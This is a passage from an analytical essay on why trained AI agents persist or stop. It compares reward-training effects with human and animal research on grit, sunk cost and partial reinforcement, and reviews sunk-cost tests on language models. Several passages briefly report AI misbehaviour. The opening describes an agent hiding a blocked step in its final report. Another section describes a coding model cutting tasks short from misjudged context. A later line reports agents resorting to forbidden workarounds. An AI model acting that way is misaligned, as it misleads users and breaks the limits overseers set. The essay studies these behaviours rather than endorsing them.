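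An agent could also stop and stay within the rules but still mislead its user. If a missing file blocked part of the work and the agent finished without mentioning it, the user might believe that all the work was complete. A grader for safe stopping therefore has to check the agent's final report as well as its actions.

### Stopping too early

Some models have the opposite problem and stop too early because they estimate that they are running out of context, the limited amount of text they can work with at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described this in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context. It did so even with plenty of context left, because it consistently underestimated how much remained. Cognition's solution was to give it a context of a million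 tokens but let it use only 200,000, so that it always estimated that it had plenty left.

The agent's mistake is misjudging the deadline. Wrapping up before a real one is sensible, and an agent whose unfinished runs score zero should learn to do it. Cognition's solution changed only how much space the model appeared to have, not the model or the space it could use, so the model's belief about its remaining space is a likely cause of the early stopping. This does not show where the habit came from. The model could have learned it from training runs that ended at a context limit or from examples of people hurrying to finish before a deadline.

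## Comparison with persistence in people and animals

If people and animals also persist because of how rewards, delays and deadlines have shaped their behaviour, then the persistence that training settings produce in agents has a counterpart in human psychology.

### Grit, escalation and sunk cost

In 2007, Angela Duckworth and colleagues defined grit as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and measured it with a questionnaire. Among new cadets at West Point, the US military academy, grit scores were better than the academy's admissions score at predicting who would finish the first summer's training.

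The main criticism of grit is that it may be conscientiousness, a standard personality trait, under a new name. In 2017, Credé, Tynan and Harms combined 88 samples covering almost 67,000 people and found a correlation of 0.84 between the two. Grit was only moderately related to performance. Grit concerns goals that people hold for months or years. An agent that starts every episode afresh has no such goal, so keeping at one task for a long time isn't grit in Duckworth's sense.

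Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is already committed to it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played a financial executive dividing $20 million between a company's two divisions. Either the student or someone else had earlier chosen one division to receive $10 million, and the student was told whether it had since done well or badly. Students who had made the first choice themselves, and learned that it had gone badly, gave that division an average of about $13 million. In the other conditions, the average was roughly $8 to $9 million. Staw proposed that people felt a need to justify their own decision.

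Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested for a sunk-cost effect in 1985 by giving random discounts to people buying season tickets at a university theatre. In the first half of the season, those who paid the full $15 attended 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. Because the discounts were random, they gave buyers no evidence about the quality of the plays, so the price should not have affected attendance.

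### What is unusual about training

When a training run hits its limit, the software resets the environment, and the agent starts again with no memory of the run except any changes to its network. People get interrupted too, but they usually remember where they were. They also have no general reason to conclude that unfinished work was worthless, whereas a value function learns something close to that when the code treats a time limit as a true ending.

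Truncation masking is even stranger, because it removes some of the agent's own experience from its learning. The nearest human equivalent may be survivorship bias. Someone who hears only from founders whose companies succeeded may conclude that founders should never quit. The comparison is imperfect because that person still remembers their own unfinished projects.

Designers also give an agent a single discount factor, whereas people and animals discount hyperbolically and their patience depends on their circumstances. Agents don't get tired or hungry either, while a person's bodily state can affect how long they persist. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports that people were less willing to wait for money after a sugary or other caloric drink. However, *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* found no effect of stress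 on how long people waited.

The most important difference is that most agents have no other use for their time. People who give up on one task can usually start another. Suppose someone faces a series of tasks like those in the stopping model. Half are solvable, each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 10% of the time, and success pays 1. Each attempt takes one step and costs nothing else, while moving to a new task takes $\tau$ steps. If the person always quits after $n$ failures, their average reward per step is

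$$A(n)=\frac{0.5\,(1-0.9^n)}{\tau+0.5\,n+5\,(1-0.9^n)}.$$

The average number of tasks solved per step is the chance of solving a task divided by the average number of steps spent on it, including the move to the next task. The best policy is to quit after 11 failures if the move takes five steps, and after 25 if it takes 50. An agent that gets only one task per episode, with no penalty for attempts and no reward for stopping, should never quit.

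That difference comes from how designers arrange the training, and they could change it. For example, they could give an agent 1,000 turns to divide among any number of tasks. Time spent on a hopeless task would then reduce its total reward, as it does for a person.

### Persistence after occasional rewards

The best-known evidence against the claim comes from animals. In a typical experiment, one group gets food every time it responds, such as by pecking a key, while another gets food only some of the time. The experimenter then stops the food, and the animals that were rewarded only sometimes keep responding for longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s. *Avian Emotions* describes it as ubiquitous, with examples in many species and conditions.

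The effect also occurs in people, although the evidence is thinner. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* tested for it in children, and *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* reports that those with ADHD showed it, but the phase without rewards lasted only two minutes. According to *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, frequent gamblers take longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding after rewards end. Gambling may have made them more persistent, but people who were already persistent may also gamble more.

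One explanation is that occasional rewards make it harder to notice that rewards have ended. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes an account based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. If every response used to bring food, ten responses without food mean ten missing rewards, but if only one in four did, it takes 40 responses to miss ten. The same reasoning applies in the stopping model. If every attempt at a solvable task succeeds, one failure proves that the task is impossible, but if each attempt has only a 10% chance of success, the agent needs many failures to reach the same conclusion.

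Sequential theory offers a different explanation, which is even closer to how agents learn. An animal that gets food after several unrewarded responses learns to keep responding when it remembers recent failures. An animal that always gets food has no chance to learn this. In the same way, when a language model fails nine times, succeeds on the tenth attempt and receives a reward for the whole run, group-average training reinforces every decision to continue after a failure. A model that always succeeded at once would learn nothing about what to do after failing.

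According to a third account, frustration theory, occasional rewards teach an animal to keep responding even while it expects to be frustrated. *Frustrative nonreward* reports that the anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide eliminated the effect in a runway, as did damage to the hippocampus. This suggests that emotion contributes to the animals' persistence, although a drug or a brain injury can also affect memory. A trained agent could show the same behaviour without anything like frustration. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* presents both the frustration and sequential accounts as well established, so the animal evidence doesn't require us to choose between them.

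An animal keeps learning after training ends, so its responses eventually fade once the food stops. A language model in use normally has fixed weights. It can learn within a run from failures still in its context, but if it starts the next run without that history, it will be just as persistent as before.

### Rewarded effort and new tasks

Persistence can also carry over from one task to another. In his theory of learned industriousness, Robert Eisenberger proposed that repeatedly rewarding people or animals for hard work makes effort itself less unpleasant. They should then work harder on later tasks, even quite different ones.

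In a 1983 experiment, Eisenberger and Masterson gave some students difficult problems and others easier ones before giving them all a new task. The students who had worked on the difficult problems persisted longer on the new task and cheated less. Because the experimenters chose the difficulty of the first problems, existing differences in personality can't easily explain the result.

Training an agent on one kind of task can also make it work longer on another. Short programming puzzles apparently had this effect on Raoof and colleagues' agent. This resembles the transfer that Eisenberger described, but it doesn't show that effort became less unpleasant for the agent. The agent may simply have learned to check its work and try again, which is useful in other programming tasks too.

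Hard work reduced cheating among Eisenberger's students, but this result may not carry over to agents. Some of OpenAI's agents increasingly turned to forbidden methods as they worked on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded forbidden workarounds, which may explain the difference.

### How people learn how long to wait

People can also learn to give up sooner. McGuire and Kable found this with 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall (*Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, 2011). Participants had ten minutes to earn as much money as they could. On each trial, they could wait an unknown time for 15 cents, or take 1 cent and start a new trial. Trials were two seconds apart.

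For half the participants, all delays between 0 and 12 seconds were equally likely. Someone who had already waited 8 seconds was sure to get the money within another 4, so giving up made no sense. The other half faced mostly short delays with a few very long ones, up to 90 seconds, so the longer they had waited, the longer they should have expected to keep waiting. Half of these delays were over 3.6 seconds, and a quarter were over 15.9. Someone who had waited 3.6 seconds without getting the money therefore had an even chance of having to wait at least another 12.3.

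McGuire and Kable calculated the value of each possible quitting time $t$. If $p_t$ is the share of delays shorter than $t$, and $d_t$ is the average length of those delays, the expected earnings in cents are

$$600 \times \frac{15\,p_t + (1-p_t)}{d_t\,p_t + t\,(1-p_t) + 2}.$$

A participant's expected total earnings are the average reward per second multiplied by the 600 seconds available. With the evenly spread delays, the best policy was always to wait, which would earn about $11.25. With the mix of short and long delays, a participant could earn about the same by quitting after 1.4 to 3.4 seconds.

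| | Evenly spread delays | Mostly short, some very long |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Always wait | Quit after 1.4 to 3.4 seconds |
| Median willingness to wait, out of 11 seconds | 9.73 seconds | 3.34 seconds |
| Median earnings | $10.69 | $7.29 |

McGuire and Kable randomly assigned participants to two groups with different delays, and didn't tell them which delays to expect. The groups began to differ within about a minute and moved further apart with experience. Because the assignment was random, the delays must have caused the difference. The participants who should have quit early did worse, earning about a third less than they could have, so they had not fully learned when to give up.

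In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, people waited longer when waiting was productive. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) argues that giving up partway through a wait does not necessarily show poor self-control, because the delay so far may have given the person a good reason to change their mind.

These experiments resemble the stopping model because they change what a person can expect from continuing and then measure when the person stops. They also suggest that human persistence does not always come from character, because the same person might look patient with one set of delays and impatient with another.

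### Why foragers stay too long

In many foraging experiments, people and animals stay at a declining source of food or money for longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. The simulated foragers trained by Wispinski and colleagues also stayed too long, and discounting explained most of the average extra time. Discounting may also help explain why animals overstay. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* found that a model with separate components for short-term and long-term rewards could account for rats' choices in both kinds of task.

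But overstaying has several possible causes. *Structure learning as a mechanism of overharvesting* lists sunk costs, impatience and the declining value of extra reward among the proposed explanations. The paper adds that a forager may not know how rich its environment is. If it wrongly believes that other sources are poor, staying can be sensible.

In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, Constantino and Daw (2015) tested how people learn the value of moving on. In two experiments, participants chose whether to keep harvesting a declining source or switch to a fresh one. The researchers changed the value of participants' time between blocks of trials, and participants adjusted their choices in response.

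The researchers then compared two learning rules. Under the first, a person keeps a running average of past rewards and leaves when the next harvest is worth less than the average reward for the same amount of time. The second was temporal-difference learning, the bootstrapped method behind many of the simulated agents. The running average explained people's choices better, so people and agents may behave alike without learning in the same way. But both rules use only past rewards to decide when to leave, and neither assumes grit or a wish to justify past decisions.

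*High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* found that people waited less when they were earning more on average, as expected if waiting has an opportunity cost. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) report in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* that people also adapt their foraging to the time available, which is similar to an agent adapting to an episode limit.

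### Sunk-cost effects in language models

Language models could also have acquired human habits of persistence from human writing. That writing includes both stories about people who never gave up and advice against putting more money into failing projects, so it isn't obvious which habit a model would learn. Models can pick up further habits from the recorded runs that developers train them to imitate.

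Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini. When the division funded first had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the second $20 million if the model had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million if it hadn't. Staw's students gave more when they had made the first choice themselves. The model may have reasoned well about the investment, but it may also have recognised the experiment, since the prompt kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972.

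Barkett and colleagues seemed to find escalation in two further experiments, but neither is strong evidence of it. In one, pairs of models discussed the investment, and the reported escalation rate was 99.2% when the models were equals and 46.2% when one had the final say. These figures don't fit the rest of the results, because the paper also gives them as the average shares for one division. That would make the overall average about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%.

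In the other experiment, the prompt described an executive whose reputation and stock options depended on a failing division. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average. The experiment had no comparison condition without those pressures. The stock options also gave the executive a financial interest in the division's future, so favouring it was not purely an effect of past investment.

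In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to distinguish a model's general tendencies from its recognition of a known experiment. The prompts either named the psychological effect under study or presented the problem as an ordinary task, and they used either the textbook scenario or an invented one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect in any condition, whereas people show a difference of about 35 percentage points. In a conformity test, the same model never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in the ordinary version, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the well-known experiment and used its original task.

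Past spending can also influence a model without changing its final choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a decision with a probability for each option, on an investment question from Arkes and Blumer's 1985 paper and a rewritten version of it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, but mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to 6–7% in the original and from zero to about 9% in the rewritten version. An agent that makes a similar choice hundreds of times might eventually act on such a difference, although Imperatrice and colleagues tested only single decisions.

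Other results point towards escalation. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value. Results clearly depend on the model, scenario and wording, so no single result can establish how language models in general treat past investment.

### Following a dead end

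Search agents provide a better test than investment questions because they have to act on their choice. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 200 small collections of invented documents, each with one chain of documents that led to the answer and another that was a dead end. They gave each agent a fabricated history of ten steps along the dead end, then allowed it 12 tool calls of its own. They counted a switch when at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain.

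Every model switched in every case when it had no history. To check whether a long history alone made switching less likely, the researchers also used neutral histories of the same form and similar length. Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead-end history than after the neutral one. The difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87% of cases after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end.

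This apparent sunk-cost effect could have a simpler cause. The dead-end history was full of names that suggested further searches, and the prompt told the agent to continue "from where you left off". The agent might have been obeying that instruction or repeating a recent pattern. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same work as either the agent's own or someone else's and detected no difference in switching. That result doesn't support Staw's idea that people escalate to justify their own choices.

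They also let agents do the early work themselves, but the first five searches returned results that favoured the dead end. Many agents answered before they reached a normal search. Most of those that continued switched, including 24 of the 25 Qwen3-Next runs. The runs that continued were a small and possibly unusual minority, so they don't cancel out the larger effect seen with fabricated histories.

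In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a game about filling fishing nets. Players chose crab, octopus or fish, and each offer added more of that animal to the net. Switching to a different animal emptied the net, but changes in the offers often made switching worthwhile. The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or switch. An ideal player would score zero, and a player who persists too long would score above zero.

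| Player | Persistence bias | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persistent. It switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate its score. Gemini's persistence was close to people's, but the human data were public and might have been in its training data. Centaur still gave up too soon after extra training on human choices in psychology experiments, so such training evidently doesn't guarantee human persistence.

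The models' behaviour in another game suggests that sunk cost may not explain their persistence. On each turn, players could try to brew any of six potions, and they could switch without losing progress. GPT-5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 99% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 94% of the time, even though its recipes were right in only 17% of trials. A tendency to repeat the last choice could explain their behaviour in both games. Molinaro and colleagues did not change how the models were trained, so their results can't show where such a tendency came from.

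### Which parts of the claim survive

People and animals also show the kind of persistence that training by reward produces in agents. Occasional rewards can make animals continue after rewards stop, and people learn from experience when waiting is worthwhile. These effects closely resemble what the stopping model predicts for an agent.

Masking cut-off runs and treating a time limit as a true ending are features of training code, and neither has a close equivalent in how people learn from their own experience. The hidden time limit in Pardo and colleagues' gridworld completely explained the agent's hopeless persistence, so a comparison with human tenacity isn't needed to explain it.

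Language models could learn to persist from either human writing or later rewards, and it is still unclear which is responsible. The sunk-cost experiments tested fully trained models, so even a clear effect would not show whether the writing or the rewards produced it.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train several copies of one pretrained model with reinforcement learning, varying only the time limit or how training treats runs that are cut off. They would then test every copy on the same impossible tasks, with the same stop action and visible limit. If the training setting causes persistence, the copies should stop at different points, in the direction the theory predicts. If persistence comes from human writing, it should already be present before reinforcement learning, and the copies should differ much less.

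Changing the reward for stopping would give a more exact test. Suppose an honest report of failure earns 0.5 at first and 0.01 less after every attempt, while success always earns 1. If there is no discounting, half the tasks are solvable, and each attempt at a solvable task has a 10% chance of success, the best policy is to stop after 17 failures. If 95% of the training tasks were solvable, the best policy would be to stop after 49. Trained agents probably wouldn't match these numbers exactly, but those trained on mostly solvable tasks should persist much longer than the others, a difference we wouldn't expect if the agents had just learned a general habit of never giving up.

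To test for sunk cost, the researchers would have to vary past effort without changing the evidence about the task. As with the theatre discounts, they could make an agent spend either 5 or 50 turns on unrelated work before it starts. They would then remove that work from its context, leave a one-line record of the number of turns, and give every agent the same remaining allowance. An agent that responds only to future rewards should persist equally long in both cases. If it persists longer after 50 turns, past effort itself matters. Running the same test before reinforcement learning would show whether the effect came from pretraining. Naming the sunk-cost effect in some of the prompts would show whether the model was acting out a familiar experiment.

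*Building momentum* offers a way to measure the size of such an effect. One of its models of human goal pursuit combines a forward-looking value with a backward-looking one:

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{future}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{past}}.$$

An agent that follows the stopping rule would have $w = 1$. Researchers could estimate $w$ for people and agents in the same task, and test whether the agents' $w$ changes when they alter the training settings.

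The animal experiments also suggest comparing two copies of a model with the same overall success rate in training. One would succeed only after a string of failures within a run, while the other would either succeed at once or fail for the whole run. If persistence depends only on how often rewards arrive, the copies should be equally persistent on impossible tasks. Sequential theory predicts that the first copy will continue for longer, because only it was rewarded for continuing after failure.
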